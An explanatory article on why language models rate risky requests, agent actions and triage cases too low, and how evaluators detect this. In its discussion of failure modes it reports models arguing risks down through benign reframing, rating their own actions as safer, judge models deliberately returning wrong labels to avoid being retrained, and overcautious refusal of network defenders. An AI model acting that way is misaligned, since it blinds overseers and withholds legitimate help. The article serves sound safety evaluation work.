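# Risk relabelling by language models: why a model rates a risky request too low, and how to detect it

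## What is a risk label, and what does it mean for a model to lower one?

Companies that run language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly use them to judge danger as well as to answer questions. They may ask a model how harmful a request is, or how much damage the next command could do. The model's answer is called a risk label. It is either a level, such as low, medium or high, or a score that software converts into a level. Usually a program reads the label before any person does, and the label has an effect only through what that program does next.

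A system may use a risk label to decide whether to block a request. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter for Bangla-language chatbots in which a small statistical model computes the probability that a prompt is unsafe. At 0.43 or above, the system refuses. Below that, it sends the prompt to review if the model is unsure, meaning that no class has a probability above 0.55, and otherwise lets it through. The system therefore refuses a prompt with an unsafe score of 0.43 but can let one with 0.42 through without review, if a single harmless class has the remaining 0.58.

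Other systems respond more mildly to a flagged request. Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5 pass it to a different model and tell the user, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Programs that act on a user's computer often stop and ask for confirmation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, point to less visible uses, where a label may determine which examples enter a training set, which failures raise an alert, or whether a person reads a transcript.

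Sometimes a risk label leads to no action, however accurate it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off both blocking and logging. The filters still flagged traffic, but nobody saw the flags. Anthropic later ran another model over the raw transcripts, and that model rated 1,197 of them high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams.

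### Three settings

In a chat, the label rates how harmful a message is. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, use four levels (Safe, Low, Medium, High) for each of four categories: sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. They label the prompt and the response separately. In 40 of 1,250 exchanges the response was more severe than the prompt, and in 32 of those 40 the prompt was labelled Safe. A correct label on the prompt therefore doesn't determine the label on the response. The label can also depend on the purpose of a message. In its tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic separates clearly concerning messages from benign ones, such as questions about prevention research, and from ambiguous ones where the intent is unclear.

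An agent is a model that uses tools to edit files, run commands, and read and send email. For an agent, each risk label applies to a single action, and the model or a checker has to assign it before the action runs. The text of a command may reveal little about its risk. For example, deleting a folder can be trivial or disastrous, depending on what is in it.

Medical triage grades cases by urgency. Many emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1, the most urgent, to 5, the least, so a *larger* number is the lower risk label. *ELICITED* (2026), a test of triage by language models, notes that rating a case as less urgent than it is may delay evaluation or treatment. Triage is also a useful comparison because the patient isn't asking for anything forbidden. If models rate emergencies too low, a trained tendency to go along with requests can't be the whole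 explanation.

### Who or what assigns the label

The easiest source of a risk label is the model already doing the work. In a self-assessment, a model judges the risk of a conversation it took part in, or of an action it took or proposes. It has the whole context, but it may rate the risk too low. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own.

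A rule is a fixed test that needs no judgement, for example "any command that deletes files is high". It gives the same label every time and ignores anything its author left out.

A trained classifier is a separate model, often a small one, that developers fit to labelled examples. The Bangla filter is one, and its developers trained it on 1,664 prompts. A trained classifier can do its one task quickly, but it may do badly on material unlike its examples.

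A prompted classifier is a general language model with written instructions to label someone else's text. Hu and colleagues built one by giving Microsoft's public definitions of severity to GPT-5, and Anthropic's later search through the contractor transcripts worked similarly. The same model can be a prompted classifier in one system and assess its own words or actions in another.

### The reference label

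A risk label is too low when it is below the reference label, which is the correct label according to a written rule, an expert panel or an outcome test.

A rule is the simplest reference for a risk label, because anyone who can read the rule can check the model's answer. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) asks a model to classify a borrower by such a rule. The borrower is low risk if debt payments are below 30 percent of income and no payment was missed, medium risk if they are between 30 and 50 percent or one payment was missed, and high risk if they are above 50 percent or two or more payments were missed.

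No such formula exists for harm in a chat message, so researchers rely on people to judge it. In the study by Hu and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled 571 of the 1,250 exchanges. Where they disagreed, two more reviewers joined them and the group agreed on a label. One of the original annotators then used the resulting guidance to label the rest. Ratings of computer code can sometimes be checked against an outcome. Khullar and colleagues compared models' ratings of code changes with whether the changes passed their tests.

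Under-labelling means giving a label below the reference label, and over-labelling means giving one above it. Risk relabelling is under-labelling something that the model should flag. The definition doesn't require the model to have started with a higher label and then changed it, although the word "relabelling" suggests this.

"Risk relabelling" is not an established term. Medical papers use the term under-triage, and *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test set in Nigerian primary care, uses "systematic downgrade bias" for a pattern in which emergencies are rated one level too low. Safety researchers use the terms self-jailbreaking, benign reframing, self-attribution bias and motivated mislabeling. Under-triage describes only the result, while self-jailbreaking and self-attribution bias each describe a way a model can arrive at it.

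Reference labels can be unreliable. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots rated emergencies too low in 5.5 percent of trials when the study's preset level was the reference, and in 8.1 percent of trials on the cases that at least three quarters of clinicians placed at the top level. Clinicians agreed less about the middle levels than about the extremes, so a mismatch at a middle level may mean that the chatbot was wrong or that reasonable doctors differ on the case.

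### One request, two labels

In an invented case, a bookkeeper at a small firm gets a warning that the office server is nearly full and tells a coding agent, "Free up some space before tonight's payroll run." The agent lists the folders and finds a 40-gigabyte one called "old_exports" that nobody has opened for fourteen months. It proposes deleting the folder, which holds the only copy of last year's client records, though neither its name nor its date indicates this.

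The firm has a written rule. Reading files is low, changing or creating them is medium, deleting them is high. The agent attaches a label to each action, and the software around it runs low and medium actions at once but holds high ones until the user confirms. (The threshold isn't far-fetched: it is the default in OpenHands' *Security*, the documentation of a toolkit for building coding agents.)

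Suppose the model labels the deletion high. The software stops and shows the command to the bookkeeper, who recognises the folder and says no, so the agent looks for space elsewhere. The agent has no information about what is in the folder, but it doesn't need any because the correct label passes the decision to the bookkeeper.

Now suppose the model labels the same command medium, perhaps because clearing out old files looks like routine maintenance. The software runs it without asking for confirmation, the server has 40 gigabytes free, and the agent reports that the job is done. The log entry reads "medium, executed", much like the hundred entries above it, and the bookkeeper learns about the deletion only when a client calls.

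The model's label was one level too low, and that removed the only check. An error of the same size lower on the scale would have made no difference. If the model had labelled a file edit low when the rule says medium, the software would have run it either way. The damage depends on whether the error moves the label below the level at which the software asks someone first, so the number of levels is a poor guide to it. In triage, a one-level error can matter anywhere on the scale, because each step down can mean a longer wait.

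### Four cases that look alike

The folder could have disappeared for quite different reasons, and they call for different repairs.

The model may never have recognised the risk, which Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call harm misidentification in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. A model can recognise a risk in general and still miss it in a particular case. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on 328 risky situations, presenting each in different forms. The models recognised the risk more than 98 percent of the time when given a short abstract description, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they matter. When given the full record of what the agent had done, they recognised it in 78.2 percent of cases on average. These models are now old, so the figures may not carry over to current ones.

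A model can also identify an error but misjudge how serious it is. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on errors in safety-critical language, found that untuned models often identified the error but assigned unstable risk levels. The worst, OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini, had a downgrade rate of 0.459.

A model can also notice a risk but treat the request as safe because it assumes an innocent purpose or circumstance. This is benign reframing. In the bookkeeper's case, the model's reasoning might note that a deletion can't be undone, then assume that a firm like this keeps backups, though nobody has mentioned any, and rate the risk medium. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes the same pattern in chat, where a model recognises that a request is criminal and then assumes that the user is a security professional, though nothing in the message suggests it.

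Lynch and colleagues report a variant they call motivated mislabeling. Models acting as judges identified the correct label in their reasoning but returned the opposite one, because they expected training on the correct label to remove behaviour they considered right. The labels recorded whether another model had obeyed its instructions, rather than a level of risk, but wrong labels of either kind would mislead a system that relies on them.

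The third possibility is that the model labels the risk correctly and goes ahead anyway. This is not risk relabelling, and a better label would not fix it. When Yong and Bach asked models to classify the prompts in a standard set of harmful requests, the models called 95 to 99 percent of them unsafe, yet they gave harmful answers to between 60 and 95 percent of the same set. Tang and colleagues found something similar in agents. When models chose the next action in the situations described above, they acted safely in only 13.3 percent of cases on average.

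Published categories often group this case with arguing the risk down. Mao and colleagues use "self-jailbreak" for any reasoning in which a model recognises a harm and then overrides its own judgement. In all five models for which they give a breakdown, more than 55 percent of self-jailbreaks consisted of adding a warning and answering anyway. Benign reframing made up 37 to 41 percent, so the self-jailbreak figure is more than twice the share of risks that models argued down.

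The boundary between "complied anyway" and "argued down" is blurry because it can depend on when somebody asks for the label. Yong and Bach asked for it right after the prompt, before the model had reasoned about how to answer. Their measurements inside one model suggest that it represented a request as less harmful once it had reasoned its way to an innocent explanation. If they had asked for the label then, it might have been lower, and the case would have counted as "argued down" instead.

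Finally, a lower label may be right. Suppose the bookkeeper had written: "old_exports is a copy, the originals are on the archive drive, I checked this morning." Deleting the folder would then risk very little. Under the firm's rule the risk is still high, so a model that answers medium has under-labelled it, but an expert who had read her message would probably disagree. A fair reference label must be based on the same context the model had, unless the rule ignores context on purpose.

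In *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a model in a simulated outpatient department gave 24.6 percent of 248 patients a lower urgency than the dataset did. Most of these changes went from medium to low, for complaints such as mild muscle pain. The paper calls them clinically defensible, and they may well be. But this isn't an independent assessment, and a model that had reasoned its way to dismissing a real risk would also produce a plausible defence.

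Whether a reason is good or merely convenient usually depends on where the reassuring fact came from. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to label single sentences in models' reasoning. Examining what the user probably wants, without reaching a justification, counts as neutral "intent assessment". Assigning the user a benign motive to justify helping counts as "intent rationalization". The same sentence can fall into different categories depending on context: a remark that something is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, and as "performative safety" if harmful help follows. People can apply such distinctions fairly consistently. Two groups of four annotators, who had all passed a screening test, reached agreement scores of 0.74 and 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they could read the whole trace. A log line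 that reads "medium, executed" doesn't show whether the bookkeeper mentioned the archive drive or the model made it up.

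## How can you tell that a label is too low?

One log entry can't show whether a label was too low. Somebody has to collect many labels, decide what each one should have been, and count the mismatches. Those reference labels may be poor, and the usual ways of counting mismatches can make a dangerous model look excellent.

### Choosing the reference

A written policy makes reference labels repeatable, especially if it includes examples as well as definitions. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) rates the risk of chatbots' answers to patients from 0 to 5, using rules that attach sample advice to the levels. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5, and suggesting a saline rinse scores 1. Telling someone with serious symptoms to wait scores higher than sending someone with mild symptoms to hospital, because a missed emergency does more harm.

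An expert panel can judge the cases that a policy leaves out, but experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree.

Outcome tests work only for actions that went ahead, though they sound more objective than a policy or a panel. If the software blocks a deletion, nobody learns whether it would have done damage. A harmless outcome doesn't prove the label right, either. If the bookkeeper's firm had a forgotten backup of "old_exports", deleting the folder would have done no harm, but a model that rated the deletion medium without knowing about the backup would just have been lucky.

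### When the experts disagree

Researchers often compare a model's agreement with people to how well people agree with each other. They usually report kappa, an agreement score that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users contradict them, reports a kappa of 0.52 between a model and an expert on one of its labels, and 0.54 between two experts. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used 80 examples and reports a kappa between models and people of 0.71 on whether a model's reasoning was unsafe and 0.74 on its final answers, at least as high as the agreement among the three human annotators. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a model as judging like a human if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average.

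A model can pass that test and still under-label. When two doctors disagree, each may be the stricter one about half the time. A model could disagree with them just as often but give the lower rating every time, and its kappa might be no worse than theirs.

Evaluators therefore also need to check whether the model's label is lower or higher than the expert's, and the answer may depend on which expert they use. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with clinicians on 50 items. All four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician. Three were more permissive than the clinicians' consensus, and the difference was weaker against the most lenient clinician. The judges' agreement with each other didn't show that they were right, since they could all be wrong in the same way.

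A sensible evaluation reports results against each expert's labels as well as the consensus, and separately counts the items that nearly all experts put at the top level. A low label is hardest to justify on those items because the experts disagree least about them. Using the strictest expert's label throughout is defensible for a filter where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but one overcautious expert then sets the standard.

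### A thousand requests

Suppose, then, that the reference is sound. In an invented example, Model A labels 1,000 requests as follows.

| Reference label | Model A: low | Model A: medium | Model A: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 880 | 18 | 2 | 900 |
| Medium | 24 | 52 | 4 | 80 |
| High | 6 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

The model under-labelled 11 of the 20 requests that the reference rates high, rating 6 of those low, yet its overall figures make it look accurate and barely biased. Its accuracy, the share of labels that match the reference, is 94.1 percent. Its mean signed error over all requests is only −0.015 levels. Signed error is the model's level minus the reference level, with low as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, so a negative value means that the label is too low.

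Accuracy doesn't reveal labels that are too low, because there are 45 low requests for every high one, and a model that always answered "low" would score 90 percent. The mean signed error doesn't reveal them either, because labels that are too high cancel them out. When the error is split by reference level, it is +0.02 for low requests, −0.25 for medium ones and −0.85 for high ones.

Labels that are too high can offset labels that are too low, so two models can have the same mean signed error but make different mistakes. For example, a Model B could label all 20 high requests correctly but rate 37 of the medium requests low and 22 of the low requests medium. Its accuracy would also be 94.1 percent, and its mean signed error would also be −0.015. The table compares the two models in a system like the bookkeeper's, where only a high label stops an action, so it counts high requests as "risky"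 and all others as "harmless".

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | matching labels ÷ all labels | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Mean signed error | sum of (model level − reference level) ÷ all labels | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Recall | risky items flagged ÷ all risky items | 45% (9 of 20) | 100% (20 of 20) |
| False-positive rate | harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items | 0.6% (6 of 980) | 0% |
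| Precision | risky items flagged ÷ all items flagged | 60% (9 of 15) | 100% (20 of 20) |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ chance weighted disagreement) | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Recall exposes the problem immediately, but it depends on which labels stop an action. If medium labels stopped an action too, Model A would flag 70 of the 100 medium and high requests and Model B only 63, so Model B would be the worse choice.

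Precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how common risky requests are, and a low figure may just mean that they are rare. If only 1 request in 1,000 were high-risk, and Model A kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would fall from 60 percent to about 7 percent.

Real models have this problem too. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that Meta tested on 1,000 items, 83 of them safety violations. The first judge found 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms. The second found 47 and raised 69 false alarms. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90 percent to 85, even though it missed more violations. The researchers instead recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recall on violations and the recall on harmless items. On that measure the first judge scores higher, 0.81 to 0.75. But they wanted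 to compare how often different chatbots break the rules, and for that both kinds of error matter equally. For a filter, one kind usually matters more, so it is better to report recall and the false-positive rate separately.

Low recall also distorts any count of high-risk requests. Collot and colleagues show that the measured rate equals recall times the true rate, plus the false-positive rate times one minus the true rate. Model A therefore counts 15 high requests where there are 20. If the true number doubled to 40, it would count about 24, so a rise of 20 would look like a rise of about 9.

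### What agreement scores leave out

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. It counts every mismatch equally, so Model A scores slightly higher than Model B in the table despite missing 11 high-risk requests.

Weighted kappa, the usual choice for ordered levels, penalises a disagreement more when the two labels are further apart. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, give the two common versions. The penalty grows with the distance between the labels in the linear version and with the square of that distance in the quadratic version, so under quadratic weights, rating a high-risk request low counts four times as much as rating it medium. When they recalculated one radiologist's agreement with a reference on whether liver tumours had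 responded to treatment, kappa rose from 0.57 without weights to 0.67 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic ones.

Quadratic weighting puts Model B ahead, but Model A still scores 0.69, close to the 0.71 that *Chain of Risk* calls substantial agreement. Weighted kappa also can't show whether a model rates risks too low or too high, because swapping the model's labels with the reference labels doesn't change the score.

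Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, and it works for any number of raters, even if some skipped items. Its formula is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

Both kappa and alpha can fall sharply when nearly every item has the same label. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. When 52 of those agreements were "yes" and one was "no", kappa was 0.18. With 27 "yes" and 26 "no", it would have been 0.77. The examiners agreed equally often in both cases, but the lopsided sample contained hardly any evidence that they could recognise a "no". Safety data are usually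 lopsided too, with very few dangerous items, so a test set needs enough of them to show whether a model recognises danger.

### Agreement by category

An overall agreement score can also hide large differences between kinds of risk. In Doshi's medical study, three models judged 1,200 answers that six small chatbots had given to 200 real patient questions. The judges marked whether each of six kinds of risky language was present and how severe it was. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as follows.

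| Kind of risky language | Presence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Drugs not to combine | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change treatment | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| High-alert medicines | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Overall risk | – | 0.48 |

Doshi calls the top four fair to good. By the social scientists' convention, only doses would support even a tentative conclusion.

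The judges did worst on high-alert medicines. The rules name the drug classes, but a judge also has to decide whether the answer mentions the drug as background or as part of advice, and the paper attributes the low score to that sort of clinical judgement.

For every category the presence and severity figures are close together. The judges' trouble seems to start with deciding whether the risk is there at all, so a more finely graded scale wouldn't help much. (Some of the closeness may be automatic, if a judge that saw no risk also entered a severity of 0.)

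The study takes the highest severity in any category as the overall risk, so five harmless categories can't dilute one dangerous one. But within a category it averages the three judges' scores, so one 5 and two 0s become 1.7. That score is reasonable if the lone judge misread the answer, but too low if that judge was the only one to spot the danger.

Agreement between three models doesn't show that any of them is right. Doshi was still checking the scoring rules against clinicians' ratings when the paper came out.

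### Right order, wrong level

Some models give a score instead of a level. The standard summary for scores is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen risky item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

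AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The Bangla filter described earlier refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43. If every score were 0.1 lower, the AUROC would be the same, but the filter would stop refusing prompts whose correct score is between 0.43 and 0.53.

Shifts like this are also common when language models grade essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model graded 30 points above the human grades and the harshest 189 points below. Yet every model's correlation with the human grades was between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing correlations would not have revealed these differences. On a set of English essays, the average grades of two trained people differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the models' averages spanned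 15 to 33 percent of it.

A harsh essay grader and a lenient risk judge make the same kind of error, because both rate things too low. In the audit, the size of the error depended on the task as well as the model. When the models gave the same Brazilian essays one overall grade instead of five separate marks, some became harsher and others more lenient. Averaging several runs made a grade steadier but no more accurate. The error could also shift between versions of a model. On average, grades fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. Regrading the same 20 essays after each update would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study, but detecting the smallest change required about 100 essays.

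The average error should be easy to correct while the model version, the kind of essay and the grading rules all stay the same. Sunkavalli's simplest method takes 100 essays with human grades, calculates the model's average error on them, and subtracts it from all the model's grades. On other essays, this cut the typical error from 191 points to 160. A slightly more flexible correction, which also stretches or shrinks the scale, cut it to 154. Ten essays were enough to get most of the benefit, reducing the error to 167.

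After correction, the model still disagrees with people about particular essays, which no general shift in its scores can fix. At a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest models wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays before correction. Correction cut that to 10 percent but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1 percent to 16 percent, so it still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong. A similar correction to a lenient risk judge would presumably catch more dangerous requests but also stop more harmless ones. Sunkavalli added these correction tests after the pre-registered part of the study, so they are exploratory, and their figures for essays are not estimates for risk ratings.

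The audit also warns that splitting errors by level, as in the example of the thousand requests, can exaggerate them. The models appeared to overrate weak Brazilian essays by 62 points and underrate strong ones by 216, but part of that pattern comes from grouping the essays by their human grades. If those grades contain mistakes, the top group includes some essays that people overrated, and even a perfect grader would mark those lower. In the same way, the requests a panel labels "high" will include a few that aren't really high risk, and a model may look too lenient for rating them correctly.

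Sunkavalli avoided this problem with the English essays by sorting them by one person's grades and comparing the models' grades with the other person's. The pattern held in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. The same check would work for risk labels if two people label each request independently.

### The paired test

A paired test is used to find out what lowered a label, rather than whether the label is wrong. The tester shows the model two versions of each item, with the same content but one other thing changed, then subtracts one label from the other and averages the difference over many items.

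For the bookkeeper's agent, the content would be the command that deletes "old_exports". The tester could vary:

- who wrote it: the same command appears as the user's, as another program's, or as the model's own (the experiments on self-attribution bias use this design)
- the stated purpose: the conversation gives no reason for the deletion, or says that it is routine maintenance
- the turn: the command comes up at the very start, or after forty uneventful steps

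Models can give different labels to identical text, so the tester should also run the same version twice to see how much the label varies when the text hasn't changed. The number of pairs in which the label crossed the threshold that triggers a check matters more than the average shift, because the average can be tiny even when a few commands went from high to medium.

A shift in the label counts as an error only once someone has decided that the change to the request shouldn't matter. Who wrote a command shouldn't affect the label, because it doesn't affect what the command deletes. A stated purpose may legitimately matter, for example if the user says that the originals are safe elsewhere.

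Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* by changing the language. Six models judged answers on topics such as financial advice, in English and in five translations. When judging whether an answer was a refusal, two of the models gave matching verdicts 99.89 percent of the time, but with an alpha of 0.00. Almost none of the answers were refusals, so matching verdicts were easy to reach and showed very little.

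A model can pass a paired test and still be a poor judge. GPT-4o-mini, judging answers it had written itself, gave all of them the same safety verdict in every language. Its verdicts were perfectly consistent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same answers unsafe. A model that labels everything low will give the same label whatever the tester changes, so the paired test needs a reference label for at least one version of each item.

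### The cost of labelling too high

The easiest way to raise recall is to flag more requests, but this also flags more harmless ones. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, measured how often models refuse people who defend computer networks. They collected 2,390 requests that students had made to chatbots during a US competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The models, which date from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of the requests, although all of them came from defenders.

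A refusal has the same effect as a risk label that is too high. The models often refused some of the most useful work, including 43.8 percent of requests about securing a system's settings and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, but they refused none about reading logs. The strictest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 19.5 percent of requests overall, and the most permissive, Llama 3.3, refused 6.6 percent.

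Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the others. Those rates imply, though, that only about 5 percent of the requests contained such a word, and that these requests account for roughly one refusal in eight. Campbell and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict the refusals. One that used a numerical summary of the whole request reached an AUROC of 0.83, while one that used only the attack words and any claim of authorisation reached 0.57, not much better than guessing. So the models were probably reacting to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones, and the words are one part of that resemblance.

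The comparison between requests with and without attack words isn't a paired test, because the two groups also asked for different things. The researchers came closer to a paired test when they examined claims of authorisation, such as a user saying they are on the defending team. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests with such a claim, but only 13.7 percent of the same tasks after the requests were rewritten to remove it. They had apparently treated an honest explanation as a warning sign. The rewriting sometimes changed other words too, including the stated reason for the request in the published example, so the test wasn't perfectly controlled.

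The 12.2 percent is probably too high because the study, like many others of its kind, identified refusals using a list of stock phrases. When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they counted 35 percent as refusals, while the phrase list gave 50 percent.

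## Where have models been found to rate risks too low?

Those refusals were overcautious, but researchers have also found models that rate risks too low when judging agents' actions, chatbots' answers and medical complaints. In most of these tests, the same models also rated some risks too high, and a few tests could detect only one kind of error. A figure for missed risks therefore doesn't by itself show that a model tends to rate risks too low.

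### Agents

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from Tang and colleagues, who built the three tests mentioned earlier from the same material. Agents attempted 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools' replies. From 934 records of these attempts, a model picked out 524 that contained a risky action. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, checked the rest by hand and kept 328.

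- In the knowledge test, a model reads a short summary of the record, for example that the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered, and says whether this was risky.
- In the identification test, it answers the same question about the full record, including the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the tools' replies.
- In the execution test, the record stops just before the risky action and the model continues the task. Another model scores the safety of what it does from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

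The researchers tested nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. The table shows pass rates for five of them. Its last two columns give the results when the execution test was repeated with two remedies, safety instructions and a verifier.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution, safety instructions | Execution, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
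| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-4 had the lowest identification score of the nine models, while the smallest Llama model reached 85.1 percent. The gap between recognising a risk and acting safely had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the models' general ability, as measured by users' votes on the ranking site Chatbot Arena.

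Only the drop from the knowledge score to the identification score concerns risk labels, since the execution test measures what a model does. At least part of that drop occurs because a summary that includes the words "without checking whether they mattered" almost gives the answer away, while in the full record the model has to notice that a check is missing. A real checker has to notice this too, so the average identification score of 78.2 percent is a better guide to its performance than the near-perfect score on summaries.

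All 328 records were risky, so a model that answered "risky" every time would have scored 100 percent. The models missed about a fifth of the risks, but the test couldn't measure how many harmless actions they would have flagged.

The verifier is a second copy of the agent's model that reads each proposed action before the agent carries it out. If it finds a risk, it criticises the action and the agent proposes another. To use the knowledge behind the high scores, the researchers added an "abstractor", which first turns the detailed record into a general summary. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, the verifier did better with this step, and one round of criticism brought most of the benefit.

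The verifier and the abstractor together raised the average execution score of eight models from 14.0 to 69.3 percent. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 55.3 percent reduction in risky actions, but 55.3 is the gain in percentage points. The share of unsafe continuations fell from 86.0 to 30.7 percent, a reduction of about 64 percent. Safety instructions alone, a much simpler remedy, raised the average score to 45.3 percent, about 24 points below the score with the verifier and the abstractor.

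Without harmless records, the researchers couldn't measure the verifier's false-positive rate either, but they scored the agents' helpfulness from 0 to 3. Compared with safety instructions alone, the verifier lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45, and raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.79 to 1.12. The verifier evidently didn't block everything, though it might still block many harmless deletions.

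*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), an older test that did include safe records, gave 11 models 569 records of agents at work, about half of them unsafe. The best model, GPT-4o, made opposite errors on different kinds of risk. When an attacker might have planted instructions in material the agent read, it missed only 8.5 percent of the unsafe records but flagged 58 percent of the safe ones. When there was no attacker, it flagged only 11 percent of the safe records but missed 28 percent of the unsafe ones. In one of these, a user leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and it turns off the security cameras too. These models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

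### Prompts and responses

Hu and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as safety graders of users' prompts and chatbots' responses. The models labelled 1,250 prompts and 1,250 responses in four harm categories, which makes 5,000 decisions each for prompts and responses. The researchers compared these labels with human labels. In the table, accuracy means matching the human label's level exactly, while recall and precision treat any level above Safe as harmful.

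| Grader | Text | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompts | 91.8% | 91.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | Responses | 93.4% | 47.9% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Prompts | 88.7% | 86.3% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Responses | 96.2% | 32.2% | 38.8% |

Both graders missed far more harm in responses than in prompts, but their accuracy was higher on responses because harmful responses were rare. The annotators found harm in only 146 of the 5,000 response decisions, compared with 854 for prompts.

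The rarity of harmful responses also explains much of the fall in precision. If GPT-5 had kept the recall and false-positive rate it had on prompts, its precision on responses would still have dropped to about 40 percent. But recall doesn't depend on how common harm is, so the fall in recall from 92 to 48 percent needs another explanation.

Severity may be part of it. About two thirds of the harmful response labels were at the Low level, against 28 percent of the harmful prompt labels, and text that is only just over the line is easier to mistake for safe. The graders therefore had a harder set of cases in the responses, and the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two jobs. Still, GPT-5 also did badly at the other end of the scale. Annotators gave a High label to seven response decisions, and GPT-5 rated none of them High. On prompts it matched about 82 percent of the High labels.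 (Seven is a small number, of course.)

Whether GPT-5 tends to rate responses too low depends on whether one compares error counts or error rates. Of its 329 errors, 240 were too high and 89 too low. But 4,854 of the decisions were on harmless responses and only 146 on harmful ones. GPT-5 raised a false alarm on about 5 percent of the harmless responses and missed 52 percent of the harmful ones. Which measure matters more to a company depends on whether it is more worried about annoying its users or about harm.

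The researchers had two other models sort the errors by type, with a third to settle disagreements. In 63 of the 76 cases where GPT-5 called a harmful response safe, the response had an educational, medical, historical, fictional or similar framing. In 143 of the 233 false alarms, the safe response contained words associated with harm, as refusals and referrals to crisis services often do. These counts are rough because models did the sorting and the first two agreed on 81 percent of cases.

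Some of the misses may be disagreements about policy. Under the study's rules, a factual account of how an early modern torture device injured people counts as medium violence, though many history teachers would call it safe. Adding a few labelled examples to GPT-5's instructions raised its recall on responses only to about 50 percent.

Checking responses only when annotators considered the prompt harmful would cover just 77.3 percent of the harmful responses. The share could differ in real use, because the researchers turned content filters off and the annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and level, so the prompts don't represent what users normally ask.

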